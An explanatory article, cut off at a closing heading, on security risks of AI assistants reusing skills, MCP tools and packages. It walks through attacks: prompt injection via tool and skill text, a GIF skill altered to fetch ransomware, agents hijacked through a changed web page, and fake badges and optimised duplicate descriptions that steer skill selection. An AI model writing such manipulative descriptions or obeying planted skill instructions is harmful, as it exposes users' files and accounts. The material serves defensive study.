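# Security risks of AI assistants that reuse library functions instead of generating code

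## What does it mean for an assistant to reuse code instead of writing it?

AI assistants built on large language models do much of their practical work by running code, whether they are reading files, querying databases, editing software projects or filling in forms. An assistant can write new code for the task, which is called *generated code*. Or it can use a *reused component* by calling or installing an existing function, package, tool or set of instructions with scripts. The choice affects speed and cost. It also affects security, because it determines whose code runs on the user's machine and who had a chance to tamper with that code beforehand.

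Suppose a user gives an assistant a PDF form and asks which fields it contains. One assistant writes a short Python script that opens the file, goes through the pages, collects the name of each field and prints the list. The model writes every line of the script for this request, and the user can read the code in the record of the session. The script itself may be deleted soon afterward.

Another assistant, given the same form, looks through its available functions and finds one named `extract_form_fields`, with the note "Reads a PDF and lists its form fields". It passes in the file's name and gets back the same list. However, a person or a model wrote that function earlier for another occasion, and the assistant picked it based on its name and one line of text. The name, the text and the parameters (the inputs the function accepts) make up the function's *description*. Assistants usually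 choose a function by its description, without reading its code.

### Four kinds of reuse

The assistant could have obtained the stored function in several ways, which differ in who wrote the code, where it runs and how much of it the assistant reads.

Installing a package is the oldest way for an assistant to reuse code. A package is a bundle of code that a developer publishes for others. An assistant that needs to read PDFs, for example, can install a package with one command and then write a few lines that call it. Packages come from *registries*, public sites such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Tools and skills now have registries too. A third-party package that a program needs is a *dependency* of that program, and so are any packages that package needs in turn, so one command can install code written by many strangers.

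A tool's code need not be in the user's project. Most assistants reach tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched in November 2024. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a host is the AI application, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, and a server is a program that offers tools, on either the user's machine or someone else's. The host runs one client for each server to maintain the connection. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally defines its parameters. The host combines the lists from all its servers and shows them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists every field of a tool definition,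 and none contains the tool's code. If the server is remote, an assistant working through the protocol has only the description to go by.

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an assistant loads when a task seems to match. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in free form, and the folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup, the assistant loads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). It reads the full instructions once it decides to use the skill, and it opens the other files only as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill with a ready-made Python script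 that extracts all the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without loading it into its context, which is the text the model can read as it works. A skill can therefore affect an assistant through both the code that runs and the instructions that the model follows.

The last kind, an *accumulated library*, has no publisher. It is a store of functions that an assistant has written or collected, described and saved for later tasks. The first assistant in the example would have started one if it had kept its script, named it and called it again for the next form. The kinds overlap. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents (assistants that act over many steps) saving working code as reusable functions, and notes that adding a SKILL.md file turns such functions into a skill.

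Research papers use the word "skill" more loosely than the makers of assistants do. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found the word used for six structurally different things, from executable programs and SKILL.md folders to small trained additions to a model's weights. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal definition that does not depend on the format. It defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π the procedure it carries out, T the condition for stopping and R the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and return values. The definition helps to show that C is the weak spot in current designs. Formally, C is a function that returns 0 or 1, but in a SKILL.md folder it is a passage of English that a model interprets to decide whether the skill applies.

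### The reuse cycle

Jiang and colleagues divide the life of a skill into seven stages, and Li divides it into eight. A coarser division is enough for security questions, and it also fits packages and tools. First, someone writes or acquires a function, describes it and stores it. Later, an assistant retrieves the function by its description and calls it. Someone may also update the function at some point, but this doesn't always happen.

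Reused code may come from a person, a model, or a model adapting code it found online. People still wrote most skills by hand in March 2026, according to *EvoSkill* (2026), which presents a system for discovering skills automatically. In an accumulated library, the model normally writes the code, which is usually admitted if it worked on the task that prompted it.

The next step is to describe the function, and a model often does this too. In *auto-documentation*, a model writes the function's name and description, which later guide its reuse. Whether a person or a model writes the description, it has to help a model choose the function as much as explain what the function does. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) gives the advice "Write descriptions for the model, not for humans." It says the description field should state when to trigger the skill, and that it helps to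 include words users are likely to type.

The function then goes into storage, which may be a public registry, a company's code repository, a remote server or a folder on one laptop. Anyone who can write to that storage can change what the assistant later runs.

Retrieval works in two main ways. An assistant can hold every description in its context and let the model pick, as MCP hosts and skill-using assistants commonly do. Or a search system can turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and return the few descriptions closest to the task. Search suits large collections better because reading descriptions costs money. In an example from Anthropic, an agent used 2,000 tokens when it opened only the tool definitions it needed, compared with 150,000 when it loaded them all. Cost is also a reason not to read the code behind the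 definitions, which is usually even longer.

The model calls a function by filling in its parameters. The code then runs with whatever permissions its environment grants, and the result returns to the model as text. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call.

The kinds of reuse differ most in how they are updated. Packages have numbered versions, and a project moves to a new one when someone changes the number or when its settings accept newer versions automatically. An MCP server may change its list of tools, but it can notify only the clients that have opted in. Because the list doesn't include the tools' code, the server's operator can also change what a tool does without changing the list. Skills are mostly reused as copies. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, collected 18,463 skills from the registry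 skills.sh and matched them with 3,709 copies in other people's software projects. About 70% of the copies were nearly identical to the original, and 53% of reused skills never changed after adoption. Reused skills rarely took in later changes from the source, which protects them from malicious updates but also means they miss fixes.

### LILO, an early case of auto-documentation

The clearest early example of a system that documents its own library is LILO, which Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) built to learn reusable functions from solved programming tasks. LILO is now dated, since it wrote programs in small special-purpose languages and relied on Codex, an OpenAI model that many generations have since overtaken. But the researchers kept the steps of the cycle separate and measured what happened when one was missing, so their work helps show why descriptions matter.

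LILO worked on three sets of tasks: editing text strings, answering questions about pictures of simple objects (the CLEVR set), and drawing figures in the graphics language Logo. Each task came with an English description and examples of inputs and correct outputs. The system started with a basic set of commands and repeated a cycle of search, compression and documentation.

In the search step, LILO prompted Codex with the library's functions, some tasks already solved and a description of a new task. It ran the programs Codex returned and kept those that produced the right outputs. A slower, conventional search then worked through possible programs systematically.

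Compression used no language model. A program named Stitch looked through all the solutions for fragments that kept recurring and made them into functions. It chose the function f that makes this sum as small as possible:

|f| + Σ |REWRITE(π)|, summed over all solved programs π

Here |f| is the size of the new function, and |REWRITE(π)| is the size of a solved program after a call to f has replaced every occurrence of the fragment. For example, the pattern for a vowel in LILO's string language is `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`, which is nine symbols without the brackets. If ten programs contain it, it takes up 90 symbols in total. Defining it once takes nine symbols and calling it ten times takes ten more, so the total drops to 19. If only one program contains it, the total rises from nine to ten and the function is not worth making. The sum falls most when a fragment is long and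 frequent. It has no term for whether a fragment means anything to a reader, and Stitch named its functions by number, so the vowel pattern became `fn_42`.

The documentation step, AutoDoc, fixed this. LILO showed a newer model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) each function with examples of its use in solved tasks, and prompted it to write a readable name and a short description. One example for `fn_42` came from a task about replacing vowels with the letter s. The model named the function `vowel_regex` (a regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for matching text) and described it as matching any vowel.

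AutoDoc named the functions one at a time, so the model could use each new name when naming the next function. For example, once a consonant appeared in the code as `(not vowel_regex)`, the model renamed `fn_51`, which contained that expression, to `replace_consonant_with_substring`. Good names made it easier to name later functions well, but wrong names could also spread, and the model sometimes wrote wrong descriptions. The loop then began again, with the names and descriptions included in Codex's next prompts. LILO rebuilt the library from the basic commands in each round, so a poor early function could drop out.

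Grand and colleagues had not originally planned to include documentation, but added it because early experiments with unnamed functions went badly. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

| Tasks | Model alone, no library | Library of unnamed functions | Library with AutoDoc | Full LILO, with conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String editing | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 | 77.1 |
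| Scenes (CLEVR) | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 |
| Drawing (Logo) | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 49.0 |

In string editing, the model scored an average of 23 percentage points lower with the unnamed library. (The paper's text gives the loss as 30.6, which is the gap between the best runs.) The drops in the other two domains are smaller than the spread between runs, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Grand and colleagues suspected that replacing readable fragments with numbered functions worked like deliberate obfuscation, because the code still ran correctly but the model could no longer infer what the pieces were for.

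Names and descriptions recovered about ten of the 23 points in string editing and none in drawing. The documented library alone did not beat the model working without a library in any domain. Full LILO did, but by only one point in string editing and only with the help of the conventional search. LILO is therefore weak evidence that reuse improves results. It is much better evidence that a function's name and description affect how a model uses it, since the same compression method produced the functions with and without documentation.

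### The same pattern in other systems

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, appeared a few months before LILO and has much the same design. GPT-4 writes a program for a task, the program runs in the game, and GPT-4 uses the error messages and feedback to try again. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and Voyager stores the program in its library, indexed by the embedding of that description. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five closest programs and shows them to GPT-4, whose instructions include the sentence "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." A related Minecraft agent, *Odyssey* (2024), has 183 compositional skills built on 40 basic ones, with descriptions that a model wrote from the full program code.

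On four unfamiliar tasks in a new game world, Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with its function library and 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, an agent that had no part in writing it. AutoGPT had failed all four tasks, but it completed three of them at least once when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's functions. Stored functions can therefore be reused by other agents, along with any flaws they contain.

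Alita carried the pattern from games to general office and research tasks. It starts with very few built-in tools and makes its own as it needs them, drawing on open-source code from the web. When a new script works, Alita wraps it as an MCP server so it or another agent can call it later. *Phronix* (2026), which describes a more recent system of this type, reports that Alita answered 75.15% of the questions in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, on the first try. Phronix turns steps that always run the same way into executable tools and matters of judgement into skills, and keeps both for later tasks.

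Current coding assistants have all of these parts, though people do more of the writing. At the start of a session, Claude Code builds a list of the available skills and their descriptions, and the model scans it for one that fits the request. By June 2026, Anthropic was using hundreds of skills internally. A skill's owner could share it informally in a sandbox folder and, once it had some users, propose it for the company's internal marketplace. No central team decided which skills went in. Anthropic also advises users to ask Claude to record what worked on a task as instructions and code inside a skill, which is a form of auto-documentation.

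### Most assistants do both

Most assistants both reuse code and generate it. Even the newly written PDF script in the opening example would almost certainly import a package for reading PDFs, because writing a PDF reader from scratch is too much work just to list a few fields.

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. In 29.5% of them, the agent added at least one line importing a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the project. The agents therefore mostly wrote new code on top of packages the project already had. The true rate of reuse is higher than 29.5%, because the study counted only newly added import lines, and an agent can also call a library that the file already imports. Agents added imports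 in 45.5% of the C# requests and 12.6% of the Go requests.

The makers of assistants recommend combining reused and generated code. Anthropic suggests storing helper functions in a skill, for instance to fetch data, and letting Claude generate scripts on the fly that combine them. In Anthropic's earlier design for MCP, the agent likewise writes new code that calls existing tools. Comparing reuse with generation therefore means comparing two parts of the same program, but it can still show what changes when more of the program comes from one source than from the other.

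### The security terms

In the PDF example, a criminal could take over the package that reads PDFs and publish a version that also copies files to an outside server. Everyone who installed that version would be exposed. This is a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through a component they trust and install.

A common precaution is an *audit*, in which people, programs or models examine a stated version of code for flaws or malice. An audit of one version gives no assurance about the next, so another precaution is *pinning*, which means fixing a component to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of new dependencies. That count included open-ended entries such as "1.0 or later", which allow new releases, so agents pinned at most 75%.

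A *description-code inconsistency* is a mismatch between what a function's description says and what its code does. It can result from a mistake, a code update that didn't update the description, or malice. *Prompt injection* means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Reuse creates many opportunities for this because tool descriptions, skill instructions and the results of calls all end up in the model's context. The Model Context Protocol addresses part of the danger with a rule that clients must treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

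A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can influence it. For the newly generated script, these include the user's request, the PDF, the model and any package the script imports. Calling a stored function adds the function's author, its description, the place where it is stored and everyone who can update it.

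## How does reuse change the attack surface?

Suppose a user tells an assistant to read a folder of invoices and save the totals in a spreadsheet. We can follow this task first with generated code and then with a reused function to see who could interfere at each step.

An assistant that generates code will probably open one or two invoices to see their layout. It then writes and runs a script that imports a package for reading PDFs and finds the total on each page. Outsiders have only a few ways to attack this process. A supplier could hide instructions in an invoice, which the model would read while studying the layout. Whoever maintains the PDF package could add malicious code to it. Models also sometimes import packages that don't exist, because the names sound plausible, so an attacker who has registered such a name can get code onto the user's machine.

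An assistant that reuses code looks for a function whose description fits the request, installs it if necessary and calls it. The malicious PDF package is still a danger, since the function probably needs the same package. The risk from the invoice may shrink. If the function returns only numbers, the model doesn't have to read the invoices, so instructions hidden in them don't reach it. But reuse also gives several other people a way to interfere.

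| Step | Generated code: who could interfere, and what they must control | Users one success would reach | Reused component: who could interfere, and what they must control | Users one success would reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoices | A supplier who controls an invoice's text | That supplier's customers | The same supplier, if the function passes text back to the model | That supplier's customers |
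| Finding a function | Nobody, as there is no search | None | Anyone who can publish a description that fits invoice tasks | Users whose assistants search that registry for such a task |
| Obtaining the code | Nobody directly, though the model may make a mistake | One user, for one request | The author, or anyone with the author's password or access to the storage | Everyone who installs the function |
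| Installing packages | A package's maintainer, or whoever has registered a name the model invents | Users of that package, or users whose model invents that name | The maintainer of any package the function needs | Everyone who runs the function with the bad version |
| Repeating the task next month | Nobody new, as the model writes another script | None | Anyone who can update the function or alter the store | Everyone who takes the update or shares the store |

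The largest difference is reach. A poisoned invoice affects one supplier's customers, whereas a single malicious skill on the registry skills.sh was installed more than 1.7 million times in July 2026, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One user can account for many installations. The attacker also needs very little to publish a skill. Early in 2026, ClawHub, the main registry for the assistant OpenClaw, required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

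### What reuse removes and what it adds

Reuse removes the new chance of error at each request, but by itself it only concentrates the risk. Suppose a model writes a flawed invoice script 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. If it writes a new script for each of 100 requests, the chance of at least one flawed script is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it writes one function and uses it 100 times, the chance of any flawed run drops to 2%, but if the function is flawed, all 100 runs are too. The expected number of flawed runs is two in both cases. Reuse lowers that number when someone tests the function and fixes it, which is worth doing for code that will run 100 times but rarely for code that will run once.

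Jiang and colleagues make the same argument when they compare a verified skill to a tested library function. They cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The benchmark measured task success rather than security, but it suggests that checking matters more than reuse.

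Reuse affects invented package names in a similar way. A reusable function imports a fixed list of packages, so a reviewer can confirm that they exist. If nobody checks, the mistake is repeated each time the function is used. SafeDep, a company that sells software supply-chain security, lists invented packages among the dangers of skills in its *Agent Skills Threat Model*, and Li and colleagues cite skills whose instructions ran packages that did not exist until someone registered the names. An attacker has little reason to register a name that a model invents once, but a name in a popular skill comes up every time someone uses the skill.

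Reuse also gives attackers a new target, the skill description that the model compares with the user's request. A skill's author can write the description to match as many valuable requests as possible. Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they say the author controls both the description and the request, since the request comes from the user.

Reuse also adds state that persists between tasks. A malicious skill can write to files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which assistants read at startup as standing instructions, so its effects continue after the skill is removed. Generated code can also write to those files if an attacker has misled the model, but an accumulated library gives the attacker another place to leave malicious code, because later tasks run the code stored there.

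### Whose permissions does the function use?

Reused code does not normally have more access than generated code. On a machine without isolation, a script the assistant has just written and a script that came with a skill both run with the user's access to files and the network. The scripts differ in who wrote them and whether anyone saw them.

A skill's permissions depend on where it runs. As Li and colleagues point out, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) through Anthropic's programming interface and with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation that Claude Code now offers. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a list of risks from a software security nonprofit, is therefore too general when it states that skills run with the full permissions of the host agent.

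Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers also vary in what they can access. A remote server cannot read the user's disk directly, but it receives whatever the model sends. For local servers, the protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker's startup command would run with the client's privileges. It requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the complete command and get explicit approval. It recommends a sandbox but does not require one.

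Sometimes the borrowed permissions belong to the server. An MCP server may connect assistants to another service, such as an accounting system, and use one fixed identity there for all of them. When a user first agrees, the accounting system stores a cookie that records the consent. An attacker can then send the user a link that starts a new request under the same identity. The accounting system finds the cookie and doesn't ask for consent again, so the attacker gets access to the user's account. Security engineers call such a server a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The guidance requires such servers to record consent separately for each client.

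A skill can list the tools it needs in an optional `allowed-tools` field, but the sources disagree on what the field does. Li and colleagues treat it as a restriction and object that Claude Code applies it while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. SafeDep lists the field as a threat because it can approve dangerous operations in advance. Ignoring the field is dangerous if it restricts a skill, but safer than applying it if it grants permissions.

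Earlier designs were stricter. ChatGPT plugins, extensions OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and were reviewed before publication. Few people used them, partly because writing them required programming and the format could not express long procedures. Skills solved both problems by no longer restricting extensions to operations declared in advance.

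### The consent gap

In late 2025 Inga Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, tested what a user allows by approving a skill once (*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, 2025). Cherny took Anthropic's own skill for making animated GIFs and added a helper function that downloaded and ran a second script while appearing to tidy up the finished image. On a test machine, this resulted in MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, encrypting the files without any further prompt. Claude had reviewed the skill's visible code before running it, according to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), but it could not see the code that the skill would fetch later. The experiment had no victims, although Li and colleagues write of users who approved the skill.

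Cherny called the problem a *consent gap*. Users approve what they can see, but the approval covers whatever the skill does afterward. Li and colleagues define the gap using sets. Let A be every action the agent can take and D the actions the skill declares. The user thinks the approval covers only D, but the skill receives permission for everything in A. The gap is A \ D, the actions in A that are not in D. For the invoice function, D might be reading PDFs and writing one spreadsheet, while A also includes reading saved passwords and sending them to a stranger.

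Several features of the approval make the gap worse. It carries over to later sessions, so the user isn't asked again. It covers irreversible actions as well as harmless ones. It is also tied to the skill's identity rather than its contents, so if the author or an intruder changes the contents, the new version keeps the old approval.

Anthropic replied to Cherny that skills are meant to execute code, that users see a warning first, and that "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." VentureBeat reported that Anthropic responded similarly to other researchers in 2026, treating the user's decision to trust something as the security boundary. This position is partly reasonable, because people are also responsible for deciding whether to trust any other program they download. But users can't tell from the warning whether a skill deserves trust, and seeing part of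 the code can make them feel that they have checked it.

Users can see more of the code they are approving when an assistant generates it than when the assistant reuses library functions. In the strictest mode Cherny tested, Claude asked users to approve new code before running it, so they could read each script first. A generated script could also download something harmful, but users could see the line that did so before approving the script.

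This advantage depends on people reading what they approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either prompting users frequently or having a model review actions automatically, with little for the user to see or control. People who face too many prompts often grant too much, so an assistant that asks about every generated script may get approvals nobody has thought about. Researchers also disagree about whom to distrust. Of the 21 proposed permission systems the paper surveyed, some explicitly trust the makers of third-party tools and others treat them as adversaries.

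Isolation narrows A, but it is optional in Claude Code and does not tie the approval to one version of a skill. Even an approval tied to a skill's exact contents would not cover web pages that the skill sends the agent to. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security used such a skill to gain control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's own files stayed harmless, but its instructions sent agents to a web page that the researchers later changed.

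### SkillSec-Eval follows a skill through five stages

A component can also go wrong at points other than approval. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) introduces SkillSec-Eval, a test framework built around five other points. At *admission*, a registry accepts or rejects a skill. At *retrieval*, a search system shortlists the skills closest to a request. At *selection*, a model picks one from the shortlist. At *execution*, the skill runs, and at *evolution*, a new version replaces it.

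The paper defines a skill as S = (M, W, P, T, V), where M is the description and related text, W the workflow, P the permissions the skill requests, T the tools it may use, and V the record of its publisher, version and dependencies. The model that selects a skill receives M and P but never W, so an attacker can get a skill selected through the wording of M alone.

Badhe and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. An ordinary contributor can only publish new skills. A tamperer can write to the registry's storage but lacks the skill authors' signing keys, which prove where a skill came from. The most powerful attacker has taken over an honest maintainer's account or a package the skill depends on.

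The experiment used 327 benign skills in 15 business areas, collected from the public marketplace SkillsMP. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the experiment does not measure how many malicious skills are in circulation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was both the reviewer at admission and the model that selected skills.

| Stage | Test | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With the defence | Effect on honest skills |
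|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 35 malicious and 10 honest submissions | 100% | 7.9% | 2 of 10 rejected |
| Retrieval | 440 requests for each kind of attack, with attack text optimised by a model | 38–92% | 0–27% | Share of suitable skills found fell from 41–64% to 6% |
| Selection | 149–385 requests for each kind of attack, with a malicious skill already on the shortlist | 5–46% | 0–9% | Not measured |
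| Execution | 250 malicious workflows | 100% | 20% | Not measured |
| Evolution | 100 malicious and 100 honest updates | 100% | 0% | 37% flagged, or 5% at a looser setting |

The three figures of 100% provide little information, because a registry with no checks accepts everything by definition. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites SkillSec-Eval as revealing "widespread malicious admission" in undefended pipelines, which presents an assumption of the test as a finding.

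In the most effective attack on retrieval, the attacker published several differently worded copies of one malicious skill. With crude, identical copies, at least one reached the top five search results for 42% of requests. When a model optimised the wording, this rose to 92%, and the copies took up an average of 2.8 of the five places.

False endorsements were the most effective way to get a malicious skill selected. The model chose a malicious skill with invented badges or ratings in 68 of 149 cases (46%), more than twice the 20% expected from a random pick among five. Misleading claims, such as that a skill ran only locally, worked 27% of the time. Direct commands in the description to choose the skill worked only 5% of the time, so the model seems to have learned to resist obvious prompt injection but not advertising.

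The defences work less well than the summary figures suggest. The retrieval filter succeeded mostly by rejecting skills of all kinds, including 158 of the 177 benign skills in that test. The execution monitor tracked secret data by looking for exact strings, so it stopped four kinds of attack completely but missed all 50 cases in which the model had paraphrased the secret. The update check compared the old and new instructions on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. Updates with hidden malicious instructions never scored above 0.46, so they were easy to catch, but a malicious update that changed a single line of a long file might score much higher.

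The admission test was small, and its rates of 7.9% for the full defence and 52.9% for simple rules alone do not correspond to whole numbers of submissions out of 35. The execution test used four simulated tools. Badhe and colleagues also tested each stage separately, and the 92% and 46% figures come from different attacks, so multiplying them would not estimate how often a complete attack works.

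### A second taxonomy and the gaps between them

Li and colleagues divide the life of a skill into creation, distribution, deployment and execution, and describe 19 threats in seven categories. They based this taxonomy on the skill specification and public reports and, unlike SkillSec-Eval, did not run an experiment. They grade the evidence for each threat and check the list against seven documented incidents, which involved 11 of the 19 threats. The other eight include the spread of malicious instructions from one agent to another, which has no documented case involving skills.

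The biggest disagreement is about installation. Li and colleagues include a deployment stage, where the user approves a skill and the consent gap arises. SkillSec-Eval goes straight from the registry to retrieval, so it leaves out this gap. It also assumes that the sandbox works, whereas Li and colleagues treat the lack of one as a major source of risk. But SkillSec-Eval gives retrieval and selection a stage each, while Li and colleagues mention manipulation of the agent's choice mainly as a variant of fake download counts and ratings.

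SkillSec-Eval can also miss changes in a skill's behaviour, because its update check runs only when someone submits a new version. If a skill uses an unpinned package or follows instructions on a web page, its behaviour can change without a new version. Li and colleagues list both cases, along with two others that have no stage in SkillSec-Eval: copies that remain after a registry deletes the original, and the poisoning of an assistant's standing instructions.

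Both taxonomies cover only briefly how non-malicious skills are created. Badhe and colleagues leave authorship outside the managed system, and Li and colleagues treat creation mostly as an opportunity for attackers. Jiang and colleagues' life cycle starts earlier, when an agent identifies a recurring task, practises it and distils a procedure. Flaws can enter a library built this way at each of those steps, even without an attacker.

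Counting categories is a poor way to compare taxonomies, because the categories describe different aspects of a threat. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates where a threat enters, how it works and what harm it does. It examined 168 threat categories from security scanners and standards and found that 59% did not specify the harm. Of 90 pairs of categories it compared across different systems, only one pair meant the same thing. Li and colleagues' list also mixes these aspects. Supply-chain compromise is an entry point, code execution is a method and data exfiltration is a harm, so a skill that steals passwords with a bundled script fits several categories.

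### Malicious, compromised and careless authors

The remedy for a threat often depends on the author's intentions, but neither taxonomy sorts threats that way. A malicious author publishes harmful code on purpose. A compromised author is honest, but someone else has taken over the account or the repository. A careless author means well but makes a mistake.

A registry can counter malicious authors by reviewing submissions, verifying identities and banning accounts. A digital signature does not help much against them, because it shows who published a skill, and a malicious author can sign one too. Cherny's experiment shows a variant in which a stranger circulates an altered copy of a skill whose original author is honest and uncompromised. A signature does help against this variant if users check whose it is.

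Compromised authors are harder to guard against because the attacker benefits from their good reputation. Li and colleagues note that a hijacked skill delivers its payload as a routine update to people who already trust it. Signatures stop an intruder who can alter the files only if the intruder lacks the signing key. If the key is stolen, it helps to compare each update with the previous version, cancel the stolen credentials and return to the last good release, without banning the author, who is a victim of the attack.

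Careless authors need tests, clear warnings and safer defaults. Gao, Zhang and colleagues describe a voice-message skill with instructions for the agent to pass an access token, which works like a password, as part of a command. Other programs may be able to read the token there, or logs may record it. Nothing in the example suggests malice. One security scanner rated the problem high severity and recommended blocking the skill, another passed the skill with a medium-severity warning about something else, and two others reported nothing about the token.

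Badhe and colleagues' three tiers of attacker don't include careless skill authors, but such authors appear in the results. The two non-malicious skills that the admission check rejected were poorly documented and requested permission to run shell commands without explaining why. Their authors should have been asked for better documentation rather than treated as suspected attackers.

Protecting against one kind of library author can make it harder to protect against another. For example, pinning a library to one version guards against malicious updates from a hijacked account, but it also blocks a careless author's fixes.

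## Is reused code safer than generated code?

Reuse by itself only concentrates risk, so the case for it depends on someone checking the shared code. Suppose 1,000 projects need a parser, a program that reads a file format such as PDF. If they all use the same one, a single audit covers them all. If someone later finds a flaw, the maintainer can fix it once for every project that updates. If each project has a model write its own parser, the same protection takes 1,000 audits, and fixing one parser doesn't fix the other 999. Zöller (2026), in *The LISP curse, now coming to your ecosystem!*, adds that hundreds of thousands of developers have tested the established libraries and that experts maintain them.

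The case against reuse also starts from the fact that many projects share the same code. Any flaw the audit missed is in all 1,000 projects, and an attacker who takes over the parser can reach every project that installs the bad version. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, had 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, according to a count reported by Willison (2026). Evans, in *you didnt review the framework either*, argues that AI has made shared code a better target because finding flaws now takes much less effort, and attackers can use a flaw in shared code against every site that runs it, rather than just one.

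### Counting the flawed projects

To compare the two arguments with invented numbers, suppose a generated parser has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw and the shared, audited parser has a 1% chance.

If 1,000 projects each use their own generated parser, and each parser has a 10% chance of a flaw, the expected number of flawed projects is 1,000 × 0.10 = 100. If the flaws are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 9.5. About 95% of the time, between 81 and 119 projects will have a flaw.

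With the shared parser, the expected number of projects with the flaw is only 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, but there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

Reuse therefore leaves a tenth as many projects flawed on average, but some harms grow faster than the number of simultaneous failures. If one hospital loses its records, others can take its patients, which they can't do if they all lose their records in the same week. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of flawed projects. The average harm is then 100² + 90, or about 10,100, for the generated parsers and 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000 for the shared one, so the tenfold advantage disappears. Under this rule, if a generated parser has a flaw with probability p, the shared parser's probability has to be below about p², rather than p, for reuse to be safer. This calculation still understates the relative risk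 of reuse, because it treats 100 different flaws as one simultaneous failure, although an attacker would have to find each of them separately.

### One model repeats its own mistakes

However, the assumption that the flaws are independent favours generation, and it is probably false. Projects that ask the same model for the same parser will tend to get similar code. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) compared six models and found that each had its own pattern of weaknesses. By the paper's scores, a model's flaws recurred across unrelated kinds of application about 18 percentage points more than within one kind, which suggests that they come from the model's coding habits and not from the task.

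Using several models may not help much. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts for small automation programs. All three email senders let an attacker inject text into the message template. All three web scrapers could send requests to addresses that should have been off limits, and all three folder-watching programs could access files outside their folders. Only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. The two papers differ on how much models resemble each other, but both contradict the assumption that models make mistakes independently.

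To add this to the example, let ρ be the correlation between flaws in any two projects, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they always occur together. For N projects, the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)). If ρ is 0.1, finding a flaw in one project raises the chance that another has one from 10% to 19%. The expected number of flawed projects is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 9.5 to 95, nearly as high as for the shared parser.

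| Source of the 1,000 parsers | Expected flawed projects | Standard deviation | Average harm, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, independent flaws | 100 | 9.5 | 10,100 |
| Generated, ρ = 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 19,100 |
| Generated, all with the same flaw or none | 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| One shared, audited parser | 10 | 99.5 | 10,000 |

Even a weak correlation therefore makes reuse much safer again. Neither paper measured ρ, so 0.1 is only a guess. Two programs with the same type of flaw may also need different attacks, which would make a repeated mistake less dangerous than a flaw in a single shared function.

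The example counts flaws, but a flaw does harm only if someone exploits it. The shared parser leads to a tenth as many flawed projects on average, so its advantage disappears if attackers are more than ten times as likely to exploit its flaw as one in a private parser. Evans puts the ratio for a popular framework at about a million to one, but that figure compares audience sizes, not numbers of attacks. Evans's argument also depends on attackers having to study each private program separately. An attacker who knew which mistakes a model tends to make could automatically test thousands of sites for them.

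### Do agents use the safe code they have?

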